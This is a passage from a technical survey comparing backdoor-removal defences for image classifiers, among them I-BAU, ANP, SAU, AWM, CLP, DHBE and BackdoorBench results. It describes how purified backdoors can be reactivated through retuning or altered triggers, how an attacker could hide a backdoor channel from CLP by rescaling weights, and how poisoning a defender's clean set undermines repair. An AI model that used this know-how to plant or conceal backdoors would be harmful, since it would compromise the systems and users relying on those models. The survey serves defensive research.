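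They also tested whether the direction of the step matters by combining BTI-DBF's reconstructions with sharpness-aware training, which moves the weights in whichever direction most increases the loss. Retuning then restored all four backdoors to an ASR of at least 92%. The combination is a weak baseline for Blend, whose ASR was still 42.49% before retuning, but the results on the other three attacks suggest that PAM's choice of direction is better.

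### The backdoor existence coefficient

Zhu, Liang and Wu (2024), in *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack*, examined purified models without retraining them. Their backdoor existence coefficient measures how far a purified model's response to the trigger still resembles the backdoored model's:

1. In each layer of the backdoored model, select the neurons that react most strongly to the trigger, using the trigger-activated change (TAC).
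2. Run triggered images through the backdoored, purified and clean models, and record the activations of those neurons.
3. Compare the activations using centred kernel alignment (CKA), which is 1 if two models treat the same images as similar and the same images as different, and near 0 if their patterns of similarity are unrelated.
4. Rescale the result so that the clean model scores 0 and the backdoored model scores 1, then average over the layers.

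If *s*ₗ is the similarity between the purified and backdoored models in layer *l*, and *c*ₗ is the similarity between the clean and backdoored models, the coefficient over *N* layers is

(1/*N*) Σₗ (*s*ₗ − *c*ₗ)/(1 − *c*ₗ)

For example, if *s* is 0.7 and *c* is 0.4 in every layer, the coefficient is 0.5.

Zhu, Liang and Wu found high coefficients in many models whose attack success rate was near zero, and concluded that the backdoors were dormant. FST had a notably high coefficient, which they attributed to the fact that it replaces the final layer. SAU, FT-SAM and I-BAU, whose objectives resemble adversarial training, had lower coefficients. For most attacks, defences with higher coefficients were also easier to break with an altered trigger, but each correlation was calculated from only six defences.

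A high coefficient could also result from shared training history. The purified model starts from the backdoored model's weights, while the clean model comes from a separate training run. We would therefore expect the purified model to resemble the backdoored one more closely in general, including in how it represents ordinary classes such as frogs and trucks, and the selected neurons may respond to those classes too. Computing the coefficient for neurons that don't react to the trigger would show how much of the similarity comes from this shared history.

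CKA is also unaffected by overall scale. If a defence reduced all the selected activations in a layer to a tenth of their size, the similarity would still be 1, even though the signal might be too weak to affect the prediction. High CKA therefore shows that a pattern of activity has survived, but not that later layers still use it.

### Slightly altered triggers

An altered trigger that works on a purified model is more direct evidence of danger, because an attacker can use it without changing the weights. Zhu, Liang and Wu searched for a single small change to the original trigger, applied to every image, that would make a purified model predict the target class again. It could alter each pixel by at most 0.05 on a 0-to-1 scale. They ran the search on 1,000 triggered images, once with access to the model's weights and once with only its output scores, and measured success on test images.

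The table gives averages over seven attacks on CIFAR-10, in percent. The last row gives the results of the same search on a model that was never poisoned.

| Model | Original trigger | Altered trigger, using weights | Altered trigger, using outputs only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 57.18 | 97.62 | 71.64 |
| NAD | 29.04 | 97.16 | 54.04 |
| I-BAU | 6.80 | 84.77 | 60.29 |
| FT-SAM | 4.35 | 95.97 | 75.10 |
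| SAU | 2.09 | 91.48 | 43.23 |
| FST | 2.40 | 96.49 | 55.27 |
| Never poisoned | – | 85.00 | 56.98 |

The search raised the attack success rate on the model treated with I-BAU from 6.80% to 84.77%, but it did just as well on a model with no backdoor, so the rise does not by itself show that the backdoor survived. When the search had access only to the models' outputs, the models treated with NAD, SAU and FST were harder to fool than the clean model. On CIFAR-10, ordinary vulnerability to universal perturbations could alone explain most of the successes.

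The gap between clean and purified models was wider in other settings:

| Setting | Clean, using weights | Purified, using weights | Clean, outputs only | Purified, outputs only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 85.00 | 93.92 | 56.98 | 59.93 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG19 | 68.80 | 85.15 | 43.60 | 51.04 |
| Traffic signs, ResNet-18 | 53.33 | 67.14 | 50.87 | 61.81 |
| Tiny ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 39.76 | 71.04 | 14.02 | 40.81 |

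Tiny ImageNet provides the best evidence that part of the backdoor remains. The target is one of 200 classes, so ordinary weaknesses are less likely to cause misclassification into it. Even so, attacks succeeded more often on purified models than on clean ones, by about 31 percentage points with access to the weights and 27 points without it. On CIFAR-10, attacks already succeeded 85% of the time on clean models, which leaves little room for a difference. Zhu, Liang and Wu found that success on purified models fell when they allowed only smaller changes, so comparing clean and purified models at those limits would be more informative.

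The size of the gap doesn't measure how many successes used the backdoor. The gap could understate the backdoor's role, because a search on a purified model might use the backdoor even on images where an ordinary weakness would have worked just as well. It could also overstate that role, because the averages for purified models include failed repairs, such as Neural Cleanse on four of the seven CIFAR-10 attacks, where the original trigger still worked at least 97% of the time. A defence may also change a model's resistance to all perturbations. Applying the same defence to a clean model would show whether it does.

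Zhu, Liang and Wu also found altered triggers using some purified models and tested them on others, where the average attack success rate (ASR) ranged from 70% to 99%. All these models come from the same backdoored networks, so they could share ordinary weaknesses as well as the backdoor. The preprint's transfer results for FT-SAM also match its earlier results for I-BAU digit for digit, so one of the two sets is doubtful. On the image-text model CLIP, after a fine-tuning defence called CleanCLIP, an altered trigger raised average ASR from 26.84% to 80.46%. However, the clean-model tests cover only image classifiers.

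Dunnett and colleagues ran the outputs-only search on traffic-sign models repaired with invertible masks (IMS), SAU and FT-SAM, using 100 clean images per class. Over five attacks and two networks, the average success rate was 60.4% for IMS, 40.3% for SAU and 61.1% for FT-SAM. They state that IMS stayed below 50% in half of the tests, but their results show it did so in four of the ten. They had no clean model for comparison, but the clean traffic-sign model in Zhu, Liang and Wu's tests reached 50.87%. This suggests that much of the vulnerability may also be present in models without a backdoor, although the networks were not all the same.

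SAU's lower figure also omits many errors. After SAU, accuracy on the altered images was an average of 67% below the model's original clean accuracy, almost as large a drop as the 69% after IMS. SAU kept more of these images out of the target class, but it did not usually restore the right answer.

### A search that excludes ordinary weaknesses

Min and colleagues tried to keep ordinary adversarial vulnerability from affecting their test. They trained a small network to generate a perturbation for each image, so that the purified model would respond to the perturbed image as its retuned version responds to the original. The first perturbations also fooled clean models, so they added a penalty for perturbations that caused errors in an exactly purified model, which they used in place of a clean one.

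With the penalty, the perturbations raised the attack success rate of purified models on triggered images by an average of 66.13 percentage points. They had little effect on clean models and rarely caused images without the trigger to be misclassified as the target class. Perturbations made for one defence succeeded 32.1% of the time on average against the others.

This is better evidence of a leftover backdoor than success on purified models alone, because the perturbations depend on both the trigger and the model's history. But the generator is trained to produce that pattern, with a penalty for perturbations that fool the stand-in for a clean model and with untriggered images that should keep their labels. A similar search might find perturbations that separate any two models, so repeating it on a pair of clean models would give a useful baseline. Min and colleagues call the test query-based,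 but building the generator requires a retuned copy of the purified model and an exactly purified one.

### BI-BAU and a wider comparison

In 2026, Zhu and colleagues, who developed BI-BAU, repeated the retuning and query-based tests with ten attacks on a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18. Two of the attacks, Adaptive-Blend and Adaptive-Patch, leave the correct labels on some triggered training images, which mixes the backdoor's features with ordinary ones. The table shows average percentages.

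| Defence | Clean accuracy | ASR after repair | ASR after retuning | ASR in query-based test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact purification | 87.35 | 0.44 | 10.04 | 1.47 |
| BTI-DBF | 85.91 | 25.49 | 68.33 | 56.19 |
| ANP | 86.34 | 17.07 | 51.35 | 44.99 |
| RNP | 84.59 | 27.22 | 52.98 | 44.84 |
| SAU | 84.42 | 10.83 | 77.73 | 45.74 |
| PAM | 83.14 | 12.86 | 45.18 | 30.72 |
| BI-BAU, known target | 83.57 | 3.97 | 16.74 | 6.53 |
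| BI-BAU, unknown target | 84.18 | 3.91 | 12.48 | 5.75 |

BI-BAU comes close to exact purification here, although Zhu and colleagues adjusted its settings to suit the attack. Their ablation shows that a low attack success rate (ASR) can reveal little about how easily a model relearns the backdoor. On four of the attacks, plain adversarial training and the full method left average ASRs less than four percentage points apart. Retuning then raised the average to 65.67% after plain adversarial training but only to 5.50% after the full method.

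The advantage was smaller on Tiny ImageNet. After retuning, the unknown-target version had an average attack success rate (ASR) of 31.91%, compared with 4.24% for exact purification, and the SIG attack's ASR recovered to 96.72%. On a vision transformer, the same version's average ASR was 19.30%, and the BadNets attack's was 54.98%.

Exact purification was not a perfect reference either. Its CIFAR-10 model relearned Refool to 70.80% and SSBA to 26.10%, while no other attack exceeded 3%. Two reflected images may be enough to teach any model to associate reflections with the target class, or the original backdoor may have survived unlearning with the true trigger. The comparison doesn't include attack-by-attack results for clean models, which could distinguish between these explanations.

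Retuning results also vary widely between laboratories. After ANP, retuning restored BadNets' attack success to 100% in Min and colleagues' main test but only to 3.60% in the BI-BAU paper's test. After PAM, the corresponding figures were 3.90% and 58.10%. Both groups used five triggered images, but their poisoning rates and backdoored models differed. The number of clean images may have differed too, since Min and colleagues used 2% of the CIFAR-10 training data, or 1,000 images, while the BI-BAU paper gives 0.02%, which would be ten images and may be a misprint.

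Zhu and colleagues also computed the existence coefficient, using only the last ten convolutional layers. Some values were negative, so they converted each coefficient *c* to

1/(1 + exp(−4(*c* − 0.5)))

On this scale, a clean model scores about 0.12 and a backdoored model about 0.88. BI-BAU's score of 0.01 for Input-Aware therefore means that the purified model resembled the backdoored model less than a clean model did, not that it had returned to a clean state.

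The coefficient and the retuning test can rank defences in opposite orders. Across the seven attacks that both cover, SAU's average coefficient was 0.12, the same as a clean model's, but retuning brought its average ASR to 80%. ANP's average coefficient was 0.48, much closer to a backdoored model's, yet its average ASR after retuning was 44%. The coefficients and the retuning results may come from different runs, but the two measures could disagree even on the same model. SAU changes all the weights, so it can alter the activations thoroughly and still leave a network that relearns the backdoor in a few training steps. ANP leaves most of the network unchanged, so many activations stay similar even if it prunes the neurons the backdoor needed.

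## How much clean data erasure needs, and methods that need none

Nearly every repair described so far needs a clean set, but for different purposes. Fine-tuning, I-BAU and SAU change a model's weights, and use correctly labelled images to preserve its accuracy on ordinary inputs. A trigger search adds candidate patterns to clean images, and with too few images it may find a pattern that works only on those. Pruning methods often use the clean set to decide when to stop. RNP, for example, stops once accuracy has fallen by about 2 points, but on a set of 50 images a single extra error lowers the measured accuracy by that much.

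### Repairs with smaller clean sets

The original I-BAU experiments varied the size of the clean set used to repair one CIFAR-10 model, which was backdoored with the Trojan Attack watermark trigger. Before repair, the model had 84.92% accuracy and a 99.96% ASR. Each cell gives accuracy, then ASR, in percent.

| Clean images | Neural Cleanse | TABOR | DeepInspect | Fine-pruning | I-BAU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
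| 2,500 | 78.39 / 6.53 | 80.23 / 33.40 | 80.63 / 10.07 | 81.36 / 99.58 | 82.21 / 6.96 |
| 500 | 78.24 / 25.66 | 77.03 / 21.92 | 80.17 / 1.14 | 78.10 / 85.68 | 80.07 / 5.20 |
| 100 | 84.10 / 99.92 | 83.50 / 99.69 | 69.51 / 1.12 | 73.00 / 97.80 | 76.90 / 4.00 |

With 100 images, Neural Cleanse and TABOR left the backdoor working almost perfectly. They also kept the most accuracy, so a defender who couldn't measure ASR would have thought them the best of the five defenses. I-BAU removed the backdoor at every sample size, but its accuracy loss grew from 2.7 points with 2,500 images to 8.0 with 100.

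I-BAU did much worse when Chai and Chen (2022) reran it in *One-shot Neural Backdoor Erasing via Adversarial Weight Masking*. With the same watermark, a similar small VGG network and 100 images, it left an ASR of 30.25%. On a ResNet-18 with a BadNets backdoor, it left an ASR of 35.61% with 500 images and 97.82% with 100. Their poisoning rate was 5% instead of 20%, and their I-BAU settings may also have differed.

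The original ANP tests covered six attacks on a ResNet-18. The next table averages the results for ANP, fine-pruning and fine-tuning at a learning rate of 0.02. ASR is in percent and accuracy loss in percentage points.

| Clean images | Fine-tuning: ASR | Accuracy lost | Fine-pruning: ASR | Accuracy lost | ANP: ASR | Accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 1.7 | 8.7 | 2.2 | 7.2 | 1.9 | 0.5 |
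| 500 | 3.0 | 7.0 | 21.3 | 2.0 | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| 50 | 24.2 | 14.5 | 34.2 | 3.6 | 2.1 | 6.5 |

The size of the clean set hardly affected ANP's average ASR, but ANP lost more than four times as much accuracy with 50 images as with 500. ASR could also vary widely between runs. Against Blend with 50 images, it averaged 5.70% across five runs, with a standard deviation of 8.87 points. Dunnett and colleagues' wider comparison was also less favourable to ANP when clean images were scarce.

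### Adversarial weight masking

Chai and Chen designed adversarial weight masking (AWM) for defenders who may have only one image per class. They found that ANP's search no longer reveals the backdoor with so little data. When they used only ten images, the perturbed network's predictions spread fairly evenly over all the classes instead of favouring the target class.

AWM therefore searches for a trigger in the input, as I-BAU does, and uses it to decide which parts of the network to weaken. It also gives each weight its own mask, whereas ANP has one mask per neuron. If θ is the network's weights and *m* the masks, AWM minimises

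α·*L*(*f*(*x*; *m*·θ), *y*) + β·max *L*(*f*(*x* + Δ; *m*·θ), *y*) + γ·‖*m*‖₁

The first term is the masked network's loss on clean images. The second is its loss when the worst pattern Δ whose absolute values sum to at most τ is added to all of them. The third is the sum of the masks, which pushes them towards zero. By default, α is 0.9, β is 0.1, γ is 10⁻⁷ and τ is 1,000.

1. Set every mask to 1.
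2. Set Δ to zero and take several gradient steps that raise the loss on *x* + Δ.
3. If Δ exceeds the limit τ, shrink it to fit.
4. Take several gradient steps on the masks to lower the whole objective, keeping each mask between 0 and 1.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, searching for a new Δ each time.

The objective above is the one to implement, because the published algorithm reverses the signs of both updates. Code that follows the algorithm literally would search for a harmless pattern and then make the masks worse.

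Suppose a neuron's sum rises by 2 when the attacker's square is present and by 1 when a wheel is present. ANP scales both responses together, so it can't remove the first without losing the second. AWM can lower the mask on one weight to 0 and leave the other at 1. It also keeps intermediate mask values, so the defender doesn't have to choose a pruning threshold. The difference matters most in small networks, which depend more on each neuron. On the small VGG network with a BadNets backdoor and 50 clean images, accuracy fell from 85.98% to 49.81% after ANP and to 73.20% after AWM.

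The next table shows results on a ResNet-18 with one image per class, ten in total. Each cell gives accuracy, then ASR. Chai and Chen count an ASR near 10% as successful removal.

| Attack | No defence | ANP | I-BAU | AWM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 87.83 / 97.90 | 60.35 / 32.83 | 60.18 / 97.33 | 76.46 / 8.98 |
| Trojan Attack, square | 88.27 / 99.61 | 68.32 / 13.88 | 45.38 / 96.27 | 78.26 / 10.68 |
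| Trojan Attack, watermark | 88.00 / 99.96 | 50.42 / 35.50 | 57.76 / 99.93 | 74.28 / 8.66 |
| ℓ₀ invisible | 88.23 / 100 | 63.42 / 22.46 | 69.26 / 95.81 | 69.94 / 10.18 |
| ℓ₂ invisible | 88.51 / 99.86 | 67.08 / 76.16 | 63.48 / 89.42 | 76.60 / 10.64 |

AWM removed all five backdoors but lowered accuracy by an average of 13 points. Chai and Chen call this loss minimal, but many users would not accept it.

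They also added AWM's components to ANP one at a time. These are the averages for the same five attacks with ten images:

| Method | Accuracy (%) | ASR (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ANP | 60.5 | 36.5 |
| Masks on weights instead of neurons | 66.8 | 12.4 |
| Trigger search added | 75.7 | 11.8 |
| Penalty on the masks added (full AWM) | 75.1 | 9.8 |

Masking individual weights accounts for most of the fall in ASR, while the trigger search mainly preserves accuracy. AWM has more than 2,000 times as many masks as ANP and still does better with ten images, so these results complicate the usual explanation that ANP needs little data because it has few masks. It may matter more that a mask can only weaken what the network already computes.

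AWM did not always remove the backdoor. Against the ℓ₀ trigger on the small VGG network, it left an ASR of 24.58% with 100 images and 45.36% with 50. Chai and Chen also found that larger values of the limit τ reduce accuracy, and they recommend a value between 50 and 1,000 for images of this size. The default is 1,000, although the Trojan Attack watermark changes an image by only about 115 in total.

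### Pruning from the weights alone

Zheng and colleagues wanted to find backdoor channels without any images. A small trigger has to cause a large change in the output, so some channels should be unusually sensitive to their input. A function's Lipschitz constant measures this sensitivity as the largest possible ratio of the change in its output to the change in its input. For channel *k* in layer *l*, the constant is at most

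‖*w*ₖ‖ · σ(*W*₁) · σ(*W*₂) ⋯ σ(*W*ₗ₋₁)

Here *w*ₖ is the channel's weights, and σ(*W*ᵢ) is the largest factor by which layer *i* can stretch a vector. ReLU never enlarges a change, so it adds no factor. All the channels in a layer share the same earlier layers, so the defender can compare them by their own weights alone. For a convolutional channel, Zheng and colleagues first fold BatchNorm into the weights, multiplying them by the learned scale γ and dividing them by the stored standard deviation. They then arrange the weights in a matrix with one row per input channel and take its largest singular value. A channel with a singular value of 0.5 before folding, a scale of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.5 would therefore score 2.

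Their method, channel Lipschitzness based pruning (CLP), deletes every channel whose score exceeds

mean + *u* × standard deviation

where both statistics come from the channel's own layer. Suppose a layer has 64 channels. Thirty ordinary channels score 0.9, another thirty score 1.1, and four backdoor channels score 2. The mean is 1.06 and the standard deviation 0.26, so with *u* = 3 the threshold is 1.84 and CLP deletes all four backdoor channels. If eight channels had scored 2, with 28 at each of the ordinary scores, the threshold would have risen to 2.16 and CLP would have deleted none. With *u* = 3, no set of scores can put more than a tenth of a layer above the threshold. CLP therefore works only if backdoor channels are both unusually sensitive and rare within their layer.

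In Zheng and colleagues' tests, CLP with *u* = 3 reduced average ASR across seven attacks on a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 from 98.72% to 2.81%, and accuracy fell by 0.67 points. With *u* = 5 on Tiny ImageNet, average ASR fell from 97.47% to 1.89% and accuracy by 1.04 points. Input-Aware had the highest remaining ASR on both datasets, at 9.88% on CIFAR-10 and 8.70% on Tiny ImageNet. CLP took 2.87 seconds on an ordinary processor. The comparison with other methods is less reliable, because three of the seven CIFAR-10 results for ANP are identical to those for NAD.

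Without clean images, the defender also has no way to tune *u*. Zheng and colleagues recommend a value of 3 to 4, but the best value for VGG-16 was about 9, which didn't work on other networks. An attacker could hide a sensitive channel without retraining. In a ReLU network, halving the channel's BatchNorm scale and shift and doubling the next layer's weights on that channel halves its score without changing the network's output. The larger weights might then stand out in the next layer, so the attacker would have to check that layer too.

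### Distilling a clean copy from generated images

Another approach that needs no real images is knowledge distillation on generated ones, in which a student network learns to copy a teacher's outputs. But a student that copies a backdoored teacher on all inputs may copy the backdoor too. Yan, Li and colleagues (2023) tried plain distillation on generated images in *DHBE*, and the students' ASR averaged about 50% and reached 98% for some triggers.

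Their method, DHBE, therefore trains the student to copy the teacher and ignore small patches at the same time. The student *S* starts as a copy of the backdoored model *B* and minimises

‖*B*(*x*) − *S*(*x*)‖₁ + 0.1·‖*S*(*x*) − *S*(*x* + *p*)‖₁

One generator learns to produce images *x* on which the two models disagree. A second learns to produce 5×5 patches *p* that, when placed at random positions, most change the student's output. Training alternates between the student and the generators and takes about six hours on one graphics card.

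On nine CIFAR-10 models with patch triggers of three sizes, DHBE reduced average ASR from 87.31% to 1.59% and accuracy by only 0.7 points. Fine-tuning on 2,000 real images left an ASR of 14.31% and lowered accuracy by 4.4 points. MESA reached a lower ASR, 0.27%, but it was given 1,000 clean images and the target class.

Yan and colleagues also tested a stronger version of the trigger, stamped on each image nine times instead of once. Most defences are never tested this way. On the BadNets models, the stronger trigger raised average ASR from 3.57% to 62.24% after NAD and from 0.41% to 11.63% after MESA. After DHBE, average ASR was still only 1.20%.

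All these triggers were patches, the only kind that DHBE's second generator can produce. Yan and colleagues justify the approach by arguing that a trigger changes an image much less than turning it into another class would. They estimate that turning a typical cat image into a dog image takes a total change of about 283, and a 5×5 patch changes an image by at most 75. A Blend trigger with α = 0.2 can change an image by as much as 614, so the argument doesn't clearly extend to full-image triggers.

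### Unlabelled and substitute images

Defenders who have no images from the training distribution can often collect images from elsewhere. In *Backdoor Cleansing with Unlabeled Data*, Pang, Sun and colleagues (2022) use distillation so that these images need no labels. To weaken the link between the trigger and the target class, they copy the backdoored model and replace some of the copy's weights with random ones, from 1% in the first layers to 27% in the last convolutional blocks. They then train the copy to match the original model's class probabilities on the unlabelled images. As long as none of these images activates the backdoor, the copy has no examples from which to relearn it.

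The table shows the results for CIFAR-10 models with six attacks. Before repair, average accuracy was 92.74% and average ASR was 97.18%.

| Unlabelled images | Accuracy (%) | Average ASR (%) | Worst ASR (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2,500 | 91.59 | 3.74 | 9.86 (WaNet) |
| Traffic signs, 2,500 | 82.59 | 17.99 | 83.89 (WaNet) |
| Tiny ImageNet, 2,500 | 91.06 | 15.32 | 61.75 (Blend) |
| ImageNet, 20,000 in 1,000 classes | 91.99 | 9.71 | 22.60 (WaNet) |

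Photographs of unrelated objects preserved accuracy almost as well as real CIFAR-10 images, but they removed some backdoors much less reliably. With the total fixed at 2,000 images, ASR tended to fall as the number of classes rose. Adding more images from the same source sometimes raised the ASR of Blend, SIG and WaNet. Pang and colleagues suspect that some web images contain faint noise similar to these triggers. If so, the original model would respond to the noise as it does to the trigger, and the copy would learn that response.

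Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Auxiliary Data in Backdoor Purification*, tested labelled substitutes with other defences. Each clean set was 5% the size of the CIFAR-10 training set. The table gives accuracy, then ASR, for a ResNet-18 with a BadNets backdoor.

| Clean set | ANP | Fine-tuning | SAU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out CIFAR-10 images | 89.03 / 1.28 | 88.72 / 1.90 | 86.79 / 0.68 |
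| Images with altered brightness | 86.91 / 0.28 | 88.23 / 1.57 | 87.58 / 1.73 |
| Synthetic images | 88.44 / 0.46 | 86.19 / 3.23 | 88.50 / 0.42 |
| Shrunken ImageNet photographs | 82.74 / 0.00 | 76.42 / 1.67 | 79.87 / 0.78 |
| The same photographs, calibrated | 86.48 / 0.01 | 85.06 / 1.14 | 83.98 / 1.22 |

Here an unrepresentative clean set reduced accuracy, but the attack success rate (ASR) stayed low. Using images the model had already seen in training preserved accuracy best but sometimes removed less of the backdoor, as with fine-tuning against the Blend attack. This is probably because the model already fits those images, so they barely change its weights, while unfamiliar images move it further from its backdoored state.

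The last row uses guided input calibration, which adds a small change to each image, at most 0.1 per pixel, to make the backdoored model more confident in the correct label. This brings the image closer to what the model learned in training. Adding the trigger may be the easiest way to make the model more confident that an airplane is an airplane, so Wei, Yang and colleagues limit the size of the change. They report that the calibrated images did not resemble poisoned ones. Calibration can't make up for a very poor clean set. On Tiny ImageNet, where the defender had only synthetic images, it raised a BadNets model's accuracy after FT-SAM from 15.39% to only 39.62%.

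Other defences need no clean data because they leave the model's weights unchanged. *From Internal Diagnosis to External Auditing* (2026) describes methods that use pretrained image generators to remove triggers from inputs before the model sees them. These can stop an attack, but the backdoor remains in the model.

### When the clean set contains poison

A defender who takes the clean set from the internet, or from the same supplier as the training data, may include some of the attacker's images. *META-SIFT* (Zeng, Pan and colleagues, 2022) tested the effect of this on a traffic-sign model with a BadNets backdoor and an ASR of 97.4%. With 1,000 clean images, Neural Cleanse reduced ASR to 18.83% and I-BAU to 12.58%. When 30 of the 1,000 images were poisoned, ASR after Neural Cleanse was 62.67%. I-BAU was more sensitive, with an ASR of 81.82% after only eight images were poisoned.

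In retuning tests, a handful of triggered images restored backdoors in purified models. This helps explain why even a few poisoned images in the clean set matter. They train the model to respond to the trigger while the defender is trying to remove that response.

Checking images by hand helps only against some attacks. Zeng, Pan and colleagues found that people were better than automated tools at spotting mislabelled images, though they still missed many. Against attacks that leave the labels correct, people did about as well as random selection. Their method, META-SIFT, looks for the split of a dataset where a model trained on one part has the highest loss on the other. Poisoned images follow a different pattern from clean ones, so this split tends to separate them. META-SIFT selected entirely clean subsets under a wide range of attacks, and defences worked about as well with these subsets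 as with randomly chosen clean images. But it needs a large dataset to select from, which someone who has only downloaded a trained model may not have.

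## Results on shared benchmarks and on larger models

I-BAU, ANP and SAU all have their main results on CIFAR-10, but their developers tested them under very different conditions:

| | I-BAU | ANP | SAU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoning rate | 20% | About 5% | 10% |
| Network | Small VGG | ResNet-18 | Variant of ResNet-18 |
| Clean images | 5,000 | 500 | 2,500 |
| ASR of a perfect repair | About 10% | About 0% | About 0% |
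| Repair stops | When accuracy matches the most effective competitor's | After 2,000 iterations | After 100 passes through the clean set |

An ASR of 10% counts as full success in the first column and as a partial failure in the other two. Results for a single method also vary widely between tests. Against Blend on CIFAR-10, ANP left an ASR of 0.46% in its developers' tests, 84.88% in the SAU evaluation and 97.24% in the BAN evaluation. A ranking based on the figures in each method's own paper would therefore partly reflect differences between the tests.

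### BackdoorBench

Wu, Chen and colleagues (2024) reduced this problem in *BackdoorBench* by running many defences on the same backdoored models. Their code covers 20 attacks and 32 defences. The main comparison tested 16 defences against 12 attacks, on four datasets, four networks and five poisoning rates from 0.1% to 10%. Testing every combination would give 15,360 results, but both this version and the 2025 journal version report 11,492. Because about a quarter are missing, overall averages may compare defences on different sets of attacks.

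The benchmark combines ASR and clean accuracy in a defence effectiveness rating:

(fall in ASR − fall in clean accuracy + 1) / 2

The falls in accuracy and ASR are expressed as fractions, and a negative fall counts as zero. A defence that does nothing scores 0.5, and a perfect one scores close to 1. The rating weights a point of accuracy and a point of ASR equally, so a defence can score well despite a large loss of accuracy. In one test on Tiny ImageNet, ANP removed a BadNets backdoor and scored 0.94, even though it lowered accuracy from 56.23% to 43.45%.

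By this rating, most defences handled BadNets easily. Blend, which also dates from 2017, resisted most of them on all four datasets. Ratings were much lower on Tiny ImageNet than on the other three datasets.

Wu and colleagues also measured how often repaired models classify triggered images correctly. The share of triggered images that received neither the target label nor the correct one was smallest on CIFAR-10 and largest on Tiny ImageNet. They attribute this to the number of classes, since a model with 200 classes can assign more wrong labels. Much of the gap is probably unrelated to backdoors, because their ordinary ResNet classifies only 57.81% of clean Tiny ImageNet images correctly. Even a perfect repair would therefore leave about 40% of triggered images with another wrong label.

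### How the ranking changes

SAU's developers used BackdoorBench's attacks and its recommended settings for competing defences, so their tests compare five methods under one protocol. Each cell below gives the ASR after repair on CIFAR-10, then on Tiny ImageNet. The averages cover only these six attacks.

| Attack | Fine-pruning | Neural Cleanse | ANP | I-BAU | SAU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 57.13 / 99.99 | 1.27 / 0.10 | 4.88 / 0.00 | 1.21 / 98.31 | 1.53 / 0.53 |
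| Blend | 99.26 / 95.94 | 99.92 / 93.21 | 84.88 / 6.11 | 13.99 / 92.96 | 6.14 / 0.06 |
| Input-Aware | 0.04 / 62.92 | 0.76 / 0.09 | 1.32 / 0.00 | 63.36 / 56.12 | 1.27 / 0.33 |
| Smooth | 98.97 / 95.25 | 1.41 / 85.56 | 39.99 / 62.30 | 21.83 / 88.04 | 4.18 / 0.97 |
| SSBA | 83.50 / 88.87 | 0.58 / 53.47 | 60.17 / 56.53 | 2.17 / 74.77 | 1.79 / 0.11 |
| WaNet | 1.09 / 3.94 | 7.53 / 0.23 | 2.22 / 0.07 | 3.37 / 94.86 | 1.02 / 85.75 |
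| Average | 56.7 / 74.5 | 18.6 / 38.8 | 32.2 / 20.8 | 17.7 / 84.2 | 2.7 / 14.6 |
| Accuracy change, in points | +0.1 / −3.8 | −0.5 / −3.1 | −0.2 / −15.0 | −2.8 / −3.7 | −1.4 / −3.8 |

I-BAU has the second-lowest average ASR on CIFAR-10 and the highest on Tiny ImageNet. ANP moves up from fourth place on CIFAR-10 to second on Tiny ImageNet, but loses 15 points of accuracy. SAU has the lowest average ASR on both datasets, but it is one of only two methods that failed against WaNet on Tiny ImageNet. Some of BackdoorBench's developers also developed SAU, so independent reruns are important. One such rerun found a higher average ASR for SAU and a much larger loss of accuracy.

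Averages are especially misleading for Neural Cleanse. On CIFAR-10, it leaves both the ASR for Blend and the model's accuracy unchanged, which suggests that its outlier test flagged no class and the defence did not modify the model. In five runs with different random seeds, reported in the supplementary material to *BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues), ASR fell sharply only when the search detected the backdoor and otherwise stayed high. An average ASR of 50% can therefore mean that half the repairs worked and half did nothing.

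The poisoning rate also affects the ranking. ANP and I-BAU did fairly well at all five rates, except against a few attacks. ASR after fine-tuning, fine-pruning, NAD or Neural Cleanse tended to rise with the poisoning rate and then fall steeply, so moderately poisoned models were the hardest for these methods to repair.

Wu and colleagues looked for the reason in a label-consistent attack on CIFAR-10. At a poisoning rate of 5%, the backdoored model already classified 99% of the defender's clean images correctly, so fine-tuning on them changed little. At 10%, it classified 92% correctly, and fine-tuning changed the network much more. They suggest that heavy poisoning makes models fit clean data less well. Another, more specific cause is that this attack alters only images of the target class, airplane, and 10% of the training set is 5,000 images, the entire class. The model was never trained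 on an unaltered airplane, so it had something new to learn from the clean images. A 10% rate may help fine-tuning less against attacks that poison images from every class.

The effect of the poisoning rate on attack success rate (ASR) can reverse from one network to another. After NAD, the ASR of BadNets kept rising with the poisoning rate on DenseNet-161, but rose and then fell on VGG-19 and MobileNetV3-Large. Wu and colleagues did not test ANP on VGG-19 because their version of the network had no BatchNorm layers, and ANP's developers had advised against using it on such networks.

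### How 183 papers tested their defences

In their review of 183 defence papers, Abad and colleagues covered nine leading security and AI conferences from 2018 to 2025. They found a narrow set of habits:

- More than 73% of the defences used CIFAR-10 or MNIST, the standard set of handwritten digits. About 20% used ImageNet-1K, the full collection of photographs in 1,000 classes.
- Most papers used three datasets, one to three types of network and one to five attacks, and compared their method with five or six others.
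- BadNets and Blend were the most common attacks. All of the five most common attacks, and all of the five most common baselines, date from 2021 or earlier.
- About 58% considered an adaptive attacker, who knows the defence and designs the attack around it.
- About 5% reported how long the defence takes to run.

In the review's conclusion, 73% is the share that used only the two small datasets, but in the introduction it is the share that used them at all. The introduction's claim is safer because it is weaker.

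Abad and colleagues also ran more than 3,000 experiments, which took over 170 days of computing time. They tested I-BAU and NAD as repair methods, and Neural Cleanse, UNICORN and BAN as detectors, but did not test ANP or SAU. The next table shows percentages averaged over several attacks and four networks. A poisoning rate of 0% means the model had no backdoor.

| Dataset | Poisoning rate | I-BAU: ASR | I-BAU: accuracy | NAD: ASR | NAD: accuracy |
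|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 0% | 0.6 | 39.6 | 0.6 | 68.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | 1% | 24.6 | 40.2 | 33.2 | 64.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | 20% | 26.2 | 38.2 | 25.0 | 62.1 |
| ImageNet-1K | 0% | 0.1 | 1.2 | 50.0 | 0.1 |
| ImageNet-1K | 1% | 0.9 | 2.1 | 50.0 | 0.1 |
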